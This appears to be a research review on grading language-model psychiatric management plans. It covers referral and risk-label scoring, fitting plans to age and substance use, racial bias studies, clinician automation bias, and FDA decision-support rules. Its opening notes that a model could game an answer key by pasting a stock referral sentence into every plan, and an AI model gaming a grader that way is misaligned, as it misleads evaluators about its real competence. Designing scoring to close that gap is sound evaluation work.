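Under-referral and over-referral need separate scores. A combined score would give the same mark to a model that refers ten people to hospital unnecessarily and one that fails to refer ten suicidal people. The answer key should also credit a referral only when the plan states a reason and a destination, so that a model can't earn the mark by adding the same referral sentence to every plan.

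### How to score a "low risk" label

NICE's advice against using low, medium and high risk categories covers people who have harmed themselves. NHS England applies it to all mental health practitioners in England and calls continued use of such categories "unacceptable". It reports that, of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and four of those five were rated "low" or "no" risk at their last contact.

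That figure needs careful reading, because staff rate most patients as low risk. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, staff rate 9,500 as low risk and 500 as high risk. Ten die by suicide, eight of them from the low-risk group. Patients in the high-risk group are nearly five times as likely to die by suicide (one in 250, against about one in 1,200), so the rating has some predictive value. It would still be a very poor basis for rationing care, because a service that concentrated on the high-risk group would focus on 498 people who would have survived anyway and neglect the group with 80% of the deaths.

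The tests of language models nevertheless require this kind of rating. Vowels and colleagues asked for a rating of none, low, medium or high, Thotapalli and colleagues for one from low to high, and Levkovich and Elyoseph for a number from 1 to 7. A model that followed NICE's advice and gave no category would have received no score. The category may also be the least stable part of the answer. When Thotapalli and colleagues ran their vignettes again, they found discrepancies in about 24% of the risk ratings but only about 3% of the judgements on admission and urgency.

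A grader who uses NICE's standard should look at what the label does in the plan:

| What the plan contains | Suggested score |
|---|---|
| "Low risk", given as the reason for no treatment, follow-up or safety plan | Fails |
| "Low risk", with no instruction to ask about suicide and no sign that anyone has | Fails |
| "Low risk", beside a proper account of the danger and follow-up that doesn't depend on the label | Passes, but loses a mark |
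| No label, but reasons for concern, a time frame and a named service | Full marks |

NHS England suggests telling colleagues "I'm very concerned about their safety today", which conveys both the level of concern and the urgency. A model can convey both without making a prediction, for example by writing "She took an overdose four days ago, nobody has assessed her, and she may not be safe at home, so the crisis team should see her today."

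The scheme needs a few exceptions. If the researcher's prompt demanded a risk category, the grader should ignore the label and mark the rest of the plan. The APA's guidelines call for an estimate of suicide risk, so the label shouldn't lose a mark under them, but a plan that omits follow-up because of the label is still dangerous. NHS England states that other kinds of risk need different methods, so using a structured checklist to judge the danger from a violent partner isn't the same mistake.

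## Fitting the plan to age, substance use and treatment resistance

A plan can include the right drug, the right referral and a question about suicide and still not suit the patient. Sertraline with a review in two weeks may be fine for a healthy man of 45. An 80-year-old man who takes a diuretic and fell last month may also need a blood test for sodium, which antidepressants can lower, and his plan should consider the risk of another fall. For a man who drinks a bottle of vodka a day, the plan should probably address the drinking first.

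There is wide agreement that plans should fit patients, but little research on how much this helps. The APA recommends a documented, person-centred treatment plan for people with schizophrenia (1C), but its searches found no studies on the subject. Researchers who grade language models have had to devise their own measures of fit.

### How graders score personalisation

The simplest method is to rate how well the plan suits the patient, perhaps from 1 to 5. This can capture things that checklists leave out. But graders disagree about what suits a patient, and a model can get a good rating by repeating details from the vignette. For example, "As you are 80 and live alone, it is important to look after yourself" sounds personal but gives the patient no advice that a 30-year-old wouldn't get.

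The second method uses triggered checklist items, which apply only to patients with a particular characteristic. Most items on ordinary checklists apply to everyone. For example, *Performance in Practice*, an audit tool for clinicians who treat schizophrenia, includes an item on whether each patient's tobacco use was assessed. A triggered item would apply only to smokers who are about to start clozapine, and would require the plan to cover what happens to the dose if they quit. Triggered items are easier to mark consistently, but somebody has to think of them in advance. A model that adds "ask about alcohol" to every plan would also get the mark for a patient who drinks, even though it hadn't tailored the plan to that patient.

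Xiao and colleagues combined the two methods in their test on late-life depression. Experts listed the age-related factors that mattered for each question, such as frailty or a recent fall, and two psychiatrists then rated each answer's fit as complete, partial or absent. To be rated complete, an answer had to use the factors in its advice, not just mention them. The psychiatrists agreed well (weighted kappa 0.77), whereas Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality they rated. The tasks and statistics differed, but listing the factors beforehand probably helped Xiao's psychiatrists agree.

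The third method is to change one detail in the vignette, keep everything else the same, and compare the two plans. This is the most direct way to test whether the detail affects the plan.

### One vignette with one detail changed

Suppose the original vignette reads: "A 45-year-old man has felt low for three months, sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends. He scores 18 on the PHQ-9. He drinks little, takes no medicines and has never had treatment for depression." His score puts him in NICE's "more severe" group, so CBT with an antidepressant is at the top of the list. The researcher then writes five more versions:

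| Changed detail | What should change in the plan |
|---|---|
| He is 80 | Ask about falls, memory and physical illness, and consider checking his sodium if he starts an antidepressant |
| He is 15 | Use the guidance for young people, and involve a parent or carer and a child and adolescent service |
| He drinks a bottle of vodka a day | Assess him for medically supervised withdrawal, warn him not to stop suddenly, and decide how to time the two treatments |
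| Two antidepressants have failed | Check the diagnosis, the doses and whether he took them, then choose from the options for depression that hasn't responded |
| He is Black | Nothing in the choice or quality of treatment |

In all six versions, the plan should still include a question about suicide and a date for review.

The method needs both details that should change the plan and details that shouldn't. A model that wrote the same plan for everybody would pass any test of racial bias but fail the other four comparisons. GPT-4 came close to this in Levkovich and Elyoseph's study of depression, where its answers hardly varied.

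Researchers also have to account for chance, because a model can write two different plans for an identical vignette. Suppose the plan changes noticeably in 25% of pairs when the researcher adds the patient's race, and in 20% of pairs when the researcher submits the original vignette twice. Race then accounts for only about five of the 25 percentage points. Random variation should make the plan worse about as often as it makes it better, so a consistent drop in quality for one group is a much stronger sign of bias than how often the plans change.

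A dental study, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), compared each answer with one for a control version of the same X-ray. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for white ones. The differences were under 0.02 points on the study's scale, and the researchers could detect them only because they had collected 25,380 assessments across the models they tested. A psychiatric study with ten vignettes could detect a large effect, but not one this small.

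### What the models left out for older people

Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, published in September 2026, is the most detailed test of how well chatbots fit their answers to age. Its 90 questions are split equally among six topics: how depression appears in later life; confusion and dementia; frailty and self-neglect; drug safety; loneliness and support for carers; and emergencies. Sixty are written as if by an older person and 30 as if by a relative or other carer. The researchers put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao in July 2026.

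The psychiatrists sorted each answer's advice by urgency into five levels: emergency help now, same-day assessment, assessment within 24 to 72 hours, a routine appointment, and monitoring at home with clear instructions on when to seek help. They didn't count "seek professional help" unless the answer included when or where to seek it.

| Share of answers | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
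| Used every important age-related factor | 64.4% | 55.6% | 43.3% |
| Ignored the person's age-related needs | 6.7% | 12.2% | 22.2% |
| Advised an acceptable level of urgency | 80.0% | 72.2% | 61.1% |
| Advised too little urgency | 10.0% | 15.6% | 22.2% |
| Advised too much urgency | 7.8% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Contained a major safety error | 5.6% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Many of the missing factors wouldn't have changed what the person needed to do next. Xiao and colleagues found that 86.7% of ChatGPT's answers covered every factor needed to decide on the right action, compared with 64.4% that were a complete fit. About one answer in eight still lacked a factor on which the decision depended.

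The worst misjudgements of urgency all concerned emergencies. The advice was at least two levels less urgent than it should have been, or was to wait when the person needed emergency help. ChatGPT made these errors in two answers, Gemini in four and Doubao in seven, all in response to the 30 high-risk questions.

Failing to recognise or act on suicide risk was the most common major safety error. This risk can be easy to miss in older people, who may say they are a burden, give away possessions or stop taking essential medicine without mentioning suicide. Other errors were more specific to age. Some answers discussed depression when the person had suddenly become confused, which can mean delirium, an acute disturbance of the brain that infections and drugs commonly cause. For example, if a daughter writes that her father has been withdrawn and muddled since Tuesday, an answer about depression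 could delay treatment for an infection by several days. Some answers gave unsafe advice about prescribed drugs, and others did too little about severe self-neglect or a refusal to eat and drink.

Answers about emergencies were often incomplete even when they recommended the right service. The psychiatrists looked for five steps: recognise how serious the situation is, get emergency help, make sure the person isn't left alone, involve someone the person trusts, and remove medicines or other means of harm. Only 40.0% of ChatGPT's answers had all five, compared with 26.7% of Gemini's and 13.3% of Doubao's. The answers most often left out the last three steps, which a relative has to take while waiting for the ambulance. In the 14 high-risk questions from carers, ChatGPT recommended emergency help 13 times but advised constant supervision 11 times. Doubao's figures were 10 and 6.

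Six of the carers' questions raised doubts about whether the older person could make their own decisions. Weak answers told the carer to persuade the person to accept help, but didn't consider that depression, psychosis or delirium might have impaired the person's ability to refuse it. ChatGPT handled capacity adequately in five of the six and Doubao in three. The sample is very small, and the researchers added the analysis of carers' questions after finishing the main one, so its results are better used as a list of things to check than to rank the models.

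The benchmark tested advice to patients and carers, and its results may not carry over to plans for clinicians. A psychiatrist who reads a plan for a suddenly confused patient would probably think of delirium without being reminded. The prompt also asked for "clear and concise language", which may have led to some of the omissions that lost the models marks. The benchmark had no matching questions about younger adults, so it can't show whether the models serve older people worse than anyone else. To test this, researchers would need to rerun the questions with the ages changed.

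### Adolescents

Age can change even more of the plan when the patient is young. NICE's guideline on alcohol misuse lowers the usual screening threshold for those aged 10 to 16, because the same amount of alcohol does them more harm. It recommends inpatient care for anyone aged 10 to 17 who needs help to withdraw, and family-based programmes for those who have other significant problems or little support. In this age group, only a specialist should consider acamprosate or naltrexone, two drugs that help adults stay sober, and only for patients aged 16 or 17 after such a programme has failed. For young people with psychosis who also misuse substances, NICE tells prescribers to set doses by age and weight and to involve children's services in the patients' schooling and housing. A plan that is sound for a 25-year-old man could therefore have the wrong setting, therapy, drug and dose for a 15-year-old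 boy.

The evidence on adolescents described so far covers only parts of a management plan. Thotapalli and colleagues asked models about risk, admission and urgency but did not ask for full treatment plans. The Canadian bipolar chatbot sometimes missed the advice on adolescents when a question gave the age only as a number. Researchers could test for that failure by changing "16" to "a 16-year-old adolescent" and comparing the answers.

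### Psychosis with substance misuse

About half of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder have a substance use disorder at some point, according to *Concurrent Disorder Management Guidelines* (Hakobyan, Vazirian and colleagues, 2020). A model that can plan only for schizophrenia without a substance use disorder would therefore be of limited use in many clinics.

NICE has a separate guideline, CG120, for people aged 14 and over who have both psychosis and substance misuse. GPs should refer anyone with suspected psychosis to specialist mental health services, whether or not they use drugs. Those services should usually treat both conditions themselves, and neither they nor addiction services may turn the person away because of the other condition. Referring a patient to the drug service and delaying treatment for psychosis until he is abstinent is therefore a serious error, though it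 sounds prudent.

The 27-year-old in the clozapine example has schizophrenia and uses cannabis. A plan that blames his poor response on cannabis earns a point on a simple checklist, but NICE expects much more. Clinicians should ask about all his drug and alcohol use and, with his permission, check his account with his family. They should remember that an amount of cannabis that would do most people little harm can badly affect someone with psychosis. They should also warn him about interactions with his medication, and base the order of treatments on how severe each problem is at the time, his circumstances and how ready he is to change.

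Whether to refer him to an addiction service depends on which substances he uses and how badly they affect him. NICE suggests joint work with specialists for severe alcohol dependence, for dependence on both alcohol and benzodiazepines, and for dependence on opioids or cocaine. It also suggests this for any substance if the person can't control their use, or if it has seriously disrupted their family life, housing or ability to function. His own mental health team would normally manage cannabis use that meets none of these conditions. A grader who gave a point for every addiction referral would reward a model that failed to distinguish between these patients.

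The APA's *Guideline Statements and Implementation* recommends assessing tobacco and other substance use at the first evaluation of anyone with possible psychosis (1C), and advises recording how the person takes each substance. It also notes that people with schizophrenia who have a substance use disorder have a higher risk of suicide and aggression, so the findings should inform the risk assessment as well as the treatment.

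The evidence for the treatments is weak because many trials left these patients out or didn't analyse them separately. The APA says that, without anything better, its schizophrenia recommendations should generally apply to them too. Hakobyan and colleagues reviewed 24 guidelines on combined substance use and mental illness and rated NICE's highest for quality. But the guidelines mostly recommended the usual treatment for each condition side by side, because few trials had tested treatments for both. An answer key can strictly require asking, warning and not excluding people, but it should allow for judgement about which treatment comes first.

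### Depression with heavy drinking

Current British guidance conflicts on when to treat depression in people who misuse alcohol. NICE's 2011 alcohol guideline advises treating the drinking first, because depression often lifts when people stop. If the depression persists after three to four weeks of abstinence, the clinician should assess it and consider treatment. NICE adds that people who have been dependent on alcohol need to stop drinking, or cut down greatly, before they can benefit from psychological therapy for another condition.

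*People with co-occurring mental health conditions*, a chapter of the UK government's alcohol treatment guidelines, also advises treating the drinking first when depression is mild. But it finds no evidence that patients benefit from delaying mental health treatment for weeks or months to monitor abstinence. It says people can benefit from therapy for depression while still drinking at problem levels, and cites a study in which harmful drinkers could do as well as other patients in psychological therapy, though they were more likely to drop out. Some of the conflict may come from differences in the patients each document covers, since harmful drinking doesn't always involve dependence.

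The APA's 2010 depression guideline is closer to NICE. It advises detoxification before starting an antidepressant where possible, but allows an earlier start if the patient was depressed before the drinking began or during sober periods.

Two plans for the man who drinks a bottle of vodka a day could therefore differ on when to begin CBT and both follow current guidance. A fair answer key would accept either, as long as the plan gave a reason. It should be much stricter about withdrawal, because stopping suddenly can kill someone dependent on alcohol. Advice to "cut out alcohol to improve your mood" could be the most dangerous sentence in the plan. The key should also require a question about suicide. *People with co-occurring mental health conditions* cites a national inquiry into suicides among UK mental health patients from 2011 to 2021, which found that 47% of those who died had a problem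 with alcohol. NICE wants a psychiatrist to see people who misuse alcohol and are at high risk of suicide.

There is little evidence on how well models handle either combination. Vowels et al. and Flathers et al. both included substance misuse in their tests, but as a separate problem, so a model could do well in both studies and still tell a dependent drinker to stop drinking overnight.

*Performance in Practice* reports that clinicians often fail to recognise or treat substance use disorders in people with schizophrenia. Ordinary care is therefore a low standard for comparison on this point, and even a model that only reminded clinicians to ask about substance use could be somewhat helpful.

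### Thirty-two consultants and GPT-5.2

*Is There a Role for Artificial Intelligence in the Multidisciplinary Team?* (Kitchen and Johnston, 2026) compared a model with a meeting of psychiatrists on another case involving substance misuse. The patient had treatment-resistant schizophrenia. About 50 clinicians, including 32 consultant psychiatrists, discussed the anonymised case at an online academic meeting in Northern Ireland, and the presenter summarised their main suggestions. Separately, the researchers discussed the case with GPT-5.2 Thinking in a single conversation, after uploading the 15th edition of the Maudsley Prescribing Guidelines, a reference book on psychiatric drugs that many British psychiatrists use.

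| Suggestion | Consultants | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Adding another drug, such as allopurinol | Yes | Yes |
| Advice from a specialist (tertiary) service on clozapine | Yes | No |
| Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) | Not openly | Yes, as a possibility |

Zaouali and Anes found that GPT-4 could recognise when clozapine was due, but this patient had already taken clozapine and stopped. The consultants wanted to know whether the patient had taken it for long enough at an adequate dose, why it was stopped, and whether it would be safe to try again with monitoring. They reviewed the ECG and the blood markers of inflammation and heart damage, presumably because clozapine can inflame the heart muscle. They also discussed long-acting injections to help with missed doses, and favoured haloperidol because the patient had tolerated it before.

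Kitchen and Johnston found the two sets of suggestions broadly similar. They thought the model mainly contributed a clear structure and a sensible order of steps, while the consultants were better at judging what was feasible given the patient's engagement, the patient's social circumstances and the local services.

The missing referral is the more worrying difference. The consultants wanted specialist help because drug use, risk and social problems, the details that made this patient unusual, complicated the decision about clozapine. A prescribing handbook is mostly about medication, and uploading one may have led the model to focus on that. If so, supplying a guideline could improve the prescription but narrow the rest of the plan.

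The ECT suggestion is harder to score. NICE's appraisal of ECT doesn't recommend it for general use in schizophrenia, so a strict grader might count the suggestion as an error. But some psychiatrists use ECT when clozapine has failed or isn't possible, and a team that has run out of options might find the suggestion useful. The consultants didn't necessarily oppose ECT either. One of them may have thought of it but not mentioned it, since a model can list more options than a meeting has time to discuss.

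One case can't show how often a model would miss a referral or add a useful idea. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and they recommend that future studies plan theirs in advance and use more than one independent rater. Nobody followed the patient to find out which advice worked. But the study used a recent model and a strong human comparison, and it tested the model on the kind of patient for whom a psychiatrist might want a second opinion.

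*Performance in Practice* notes that a significant proportion of people with treatment-resistant schizophrenia don't receive clozapine. For them, a model that reliably checked whether clozapine had been tried might do more good than one that could discuss ECT at a specialist level.

### When the patient's race changes the plan

A model's answer can also change with details that should not affect it. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya et al., 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3 that runs on a local computer, on ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had one version that gave no sign of the patient's race, one that implied it and one that said the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the answers and scored them for bias.

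The models often proposed inferior treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race, though their diagnoses showed little bias. NewMes-15 was the most biased and Gemini the least. This is a problem for hospitals that would rather run a medical model on their own computers to keep patients' records private.

The study is small. The psychologists scored 120 answers, which matches ten cases in three versions given to four models, so each model answered each version of a case only once. If a plan got worse when the patient was Black, some of the difference could have been ordinary variation between runs. Chance alone wouldn't usually shift the plans in the same direction across several models, but repeated runs would show how much of the effect was real. The scores also depended on two people's judgement, and the models are now old.

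Other research is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. In another, its diagnoses were about equally accurate for all groups. These results are compatible with each other and with Bouguettaya and colleagues' finding, because a model can recognise the same illness in two people but recommend less care for one of them, a difference that a bias test would miss if it checked only diagnoses.

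A much larger study outside psychiatry used the same approach. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models sometimes changed the urgency, tests, treatment or mental health evaluation even though the clinical facts were identical. The results for Black women in Perlis and colleagues' bipolar study hinted at the same problem.

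Clinicians can have this bias too. In *Race-based biases in psychological distress and treatment judgments* (2023), mental health professionals judged that the same problems would distress Black people less than white people. Race had no significant direct effect on their treatment recommendations, but an exploratory analysis suggested that the lower distress estimates influenced those recommendations. A biased model could reinforce such a judgement, and a clinician who shares the model's bias is less able to notice it.

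Scoring each plan separately against NICE or APA guidelines can easily miss racial bias. For example, the plan for a white patient might offer weekly CBT with an antidepressant, while the plan for an otherwise identical Black patient offers an antidepressant and a leaflet about support groups. A lenient grader could pass both because patients may choose a drug alone, so someone has to compare the plans to detect the bias.

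Leaving race out of the prompt is at best a partial remedy, since the models also proposed worse treatment when the case only implied the patient's race. Occasionally, leaving it out would also remove information the prescriber needs. Some healthy people, many of them of African or Middle Eastern descent, naturally have low neutrophil counts, and the safety rules for clozapine allow for this. A plan for a Black patient uses race properly when it mentions this possibility, but not when it drops the offer of CBT.

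## Whether clinicians and trainees catch the errors

Clinicians who share a model's bias are poor at catching it, yet nearly everyone who writes about AI-written plans assumes that a clinician will check them. Researchers who think models are good enough to help with plans expect a GP to discard the occasional bad suggestion. Those who worry about complex cases want a psychiatrist to read the plan first. Those who distrust adherence scores need someone to judge whether a departure from the guideline suits the patient. All three positions are weaker if clinicians miss many errors.

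Three studies published in 2026 directly address this question, but all took place in general primary care, not psychiatry. Two psychiatric studies involved trainees, but neither tested whether a trainee would stop a dangerous plan.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that this bias can cause errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt it. For example, a GP might prescribe ibuprofen to a patient on lithium because the plan lists ibuprofen. Another GP, who would normally order a lithium level, might forget to because the plan doesn't mention one.

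The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for this, so the evidence comes from outside medicine.

Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion overstates automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. Suppose 100 GPs read about a woman with bipolar disorder who mentions only her low mood, and 40 of them would start an antidepressant on its own. If 55 do so after reading an AI-written plan that recommends it, the plan has misled about 15 of them.

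### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians, run most of the consultations there. They could click a button in the patient's electronic record to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. Only 5% concerned neurological or psychiatric problems.

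The reviewers judged that 99% of GPT-4o's responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%), most often because GPT-4o recommended an unsuitable drug or missed a critical diagnosis. Only 14 responses failed on guideline adherence, so a study that measured adherence alone would have missed at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful ones.

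The clinical officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases (22%), partly adopted it in 42 (37%) and didn't act on it in 48 (42%). Their own first notes contained a safety problem in 547 consultations, and GPT-4o's comments led them to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). In another 362 consultations, they kept a risky plan despite the model's helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

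The 58% adoption rate probably overstates how often GPT-4o led officers into mistakes, so automation bias may explain only part of it. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had flagged as major concerns, most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer can adopt that kind of advice by leaving the plan unchanged, whereas following good advice usually means changing it. The study also had no comparison group without the tool.

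Many of the major concerns were also matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had flagged 10 of the 37. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. But a model's output that agrees with an existing mistake can still cause harm if the clinician treats it as a second opinion and stops checking.

### Good advice that clinicians ignored

The same clinics then took part in a randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The new version used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. It ran automatically as the officer typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal to show how serious any problem was.

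Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, though a modest one is still possible.

Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate treatment plan in the officers' records when the officers had the tool (odds ratio 1.71), but this didn't lead to a measurable difference for patients. Psychiatric studies that grade only the plan may therefore not show whether patients benefit.

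Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe to any degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since so few alerts were unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to follow good advice rather than cases of automation bias.

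Clinicians may ignore alerts partly because of earlier bad experiences. Those in the network had told researchers they lost confidence in the first version when it suggested drugs that were unavailable or not in the local protocol. British GPs might react the same way to a model that mixes American and British advice. A GP who has learned to skip its recommendations could also skip a correct warning about valproate.

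The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It is also a poor guide to severe mental illness, because it excluded people who lacked the mental capacity to consent and people who needed immediate emergency care. That would rule out many patients in acute psychosis or just after an overdose. Fourteen days is too short to judge most psychiatric treatment, since NICE allows four weeks before a clinician concludes that an antidepressant isn't working.

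### Thirteen Spanish doctors and a wrong suggestion

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The researchers showed the suggestions to the doctor in a randomly chosen 140 of the 260 consultations and hid them in the rest. This let them count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions, a comparison the Kenyan safety study lacked.

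| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Consultations in which the assistant's main suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

The assistant improved the doctors' accuracy overall. When it was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion matched it more often than doctors who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), which is consistent with anything from no automation bias to a great deal of it. To detect a difference of 16.5 points with 80% power, a study would need roughly 140 consultations with a wrong suggestion in each group, nearly three times as many as this one had.

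The 40.4% matters as much as the 56.9%. The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors often made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without any prompting. This makes a human check less effective, because it works best when the human and the machine make different mistakes.

In an exploratory analysis, showing doctors the suggestions raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest. This fits the idea that a bad suggestion does more harm when the doctor already has a good answer. But the researchers defined a case as hard if the unaided doctors had got it wrong, so some of the improvement on hard cases could be due to chance.

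The assistant could look up more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, but its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The doctors still rated it 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, so their approval is little evidence that they would notice its mistakes. The study tested diagnoses, not management plans, and the doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, which would make almost any assistant look better. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

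### Psychiatry residents with GPT-4's answers

*Promises and pitfalls of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis* (Bang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 test of 11 psychiatry residents at a South Korean hospital. The residents diagnosed 21 written cases and answered 95 multiple-choice questions, all from books based on the APA's diagnostic manual. They then retook the questions on which they had disagreed with GPT-4, this time seeing its answers.

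| | Residents alone | Residents with GPT-4's answers | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (F1 score) | 47.4% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 62.0% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Diagnoses that can't go together | 0.9% | 1.7% | 30.5% |

The residents scored much higher with GPT-4's answers, but we can't tell from the scores whether the residents learned anything. A resident who copied every answer would have scored about 85% on the multiple-choice questions. There was also no comparison group that retook the questions without help, so some of the improvement could have come from a second try.

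Their answers also became more like GPT-4's. Bang and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of answers two lists share by the number that appear in either. If a resident writes "depression" and GPT-4 writes "depression, adjustment disorder", the index is 0.5. It rose from 0.26 to 0.42 for the diagnoses and from 0.46 to 0.87 for the multiple-choice questions. Some of that rise is harmless. GPT-4 was usually right on the multiple-choice questions, so a resident who switched to the right answer usually switched to GPT-4's as well.

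GPT-4 often gave two diagnoses that exclude each other, such as major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder. The residents rarely copied this mistake, and their own rate of making it didn't increase significantly, which is one good sign that they were thinking. They had presumably learned that a patient can't have both disorders, so they could spot the error.

The study didn't test management plans, and a missing blood test is much harder to notice than a conflict between two diagnoses. The published averages also don't show how often residents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from GPT-4, which would be the most direct measure of automation bias.

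### Fifty-two minutes or ten seconds

Abbas and colleagues tested case formulations, which explain how a patient's history and circumstances led to the present illness. The British trainees and other junior doctors scored 8.3 points higher than GPT-3.5 on a 36-point scale, mostly because their formulations covered more of the relevant information. The doctors and GPT-3.5 didn't differ significantly in how well they tied the information together.

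The doctors took an average of 52 minutes per formulation, compared with less than ten seconds for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 introduced no factual errors, while two of the doctors did, one of them by adding a drug that wasn't in the history. GPT-3.5's weakness was therefore mainly that it left things out. The study used only three cases, and one consultant did all the scoring. A current model would probably cover more of the history than GPT-3.5 did.

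Abbas and colleagues suggest that AI could write a first draft for a clinician to refine. This would help a busy service if refining the draft took much less than 52 minutes and the result were as good, but they didn't test either. The doctor would still have to read the whole history to find what the draft left out. A doctor who only improves the wording will finish quickly but leave the omissions in place.

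### What a trainee may fail to learn

For a trainee, the 52 minutes are also practice. Building a formulation from a patient's history teaches trainees which facts matter, and they later need that knowledge to check a model's work. A trainee who always starts from a finished draft may get better marks this year but be worse at catching the model's errors in five years.

The fear that trainees will rely too much on AI is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far. Muhammad, Sharp and colleagues (2026) list overreliance as a risk, especially for novices, in their narrative review *Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training*. But they found few studies of how AI teaching affects trainees' competence, reasoning or ability to recognise errors. The evidence for a benefit is also limited, because Bang and colleagues tested residents with the model's answers on the screen. A better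 study would test the residents again months later without the model.

Muhammad and colleagues also describe two studies from outside psychiatry. In one, 129 first-year medical students received feedback on their clinical reasoning from either a chatbot or an expert. The two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly, but the students with expert feedback did better on complicated cases. In the other, a language model summarized 100 hospital stays. Residents edited the model's summaries less than those written by doctors, and senior doctors rated the model's more complete, but these also contained significantly more invented statements. Fewer edits therefore don't reliably indicate that a summary needs less correction.

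Teachers worry most about errors that a novice can't see. A consultant will notice immediately if a plan to start clozapine omits the blood count, because she has ordered it many times. A trainee in his first month may not know about the test, and he can't learn about it from a plan that leaves it out. Fluent writing makes such omissions even harder to notice.

Muhammad and colleagues recommend that trainees learn interviewing, observation and diagnosis first, and use AI with patients only later and under supervision. They also suggest having trainees compare their own formulations with the software's recommendations. The supervisor could then see what trainees thought before the model influenced them, but only if they write their formulations first.

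### The FDA's rules for decision support

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in 2016, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. To qualify, a software function must meet four criteria:

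1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

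One of the FDA's examples is close to a psychiatric management plan. Software drafts a treatment plan, possibly including medication, for a patient with cognitive impairment, and a clinician reviews, revises and finalises it. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for such software, even if the software gives only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. If the same software also analysed brain scans, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The FDA probably wouldn't enforce those requirements for a tool that plans depression treatment from a patient's notes either.

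The FDA thinks software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. A tool that advises whether a suicidal patient can safely go home tonight would therefore probably count as a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers also counts as one.

To help clinicians check the advice, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, identify the guidelines it uses by date or version, and have it flag any missing patient information. Flagging missing information could be especially useful in psychiatry. A plan that begins "The notes don't mention whether anyone has asked about suicide" would alert the GP to an omission they might otherwise miss, so they could act on it.

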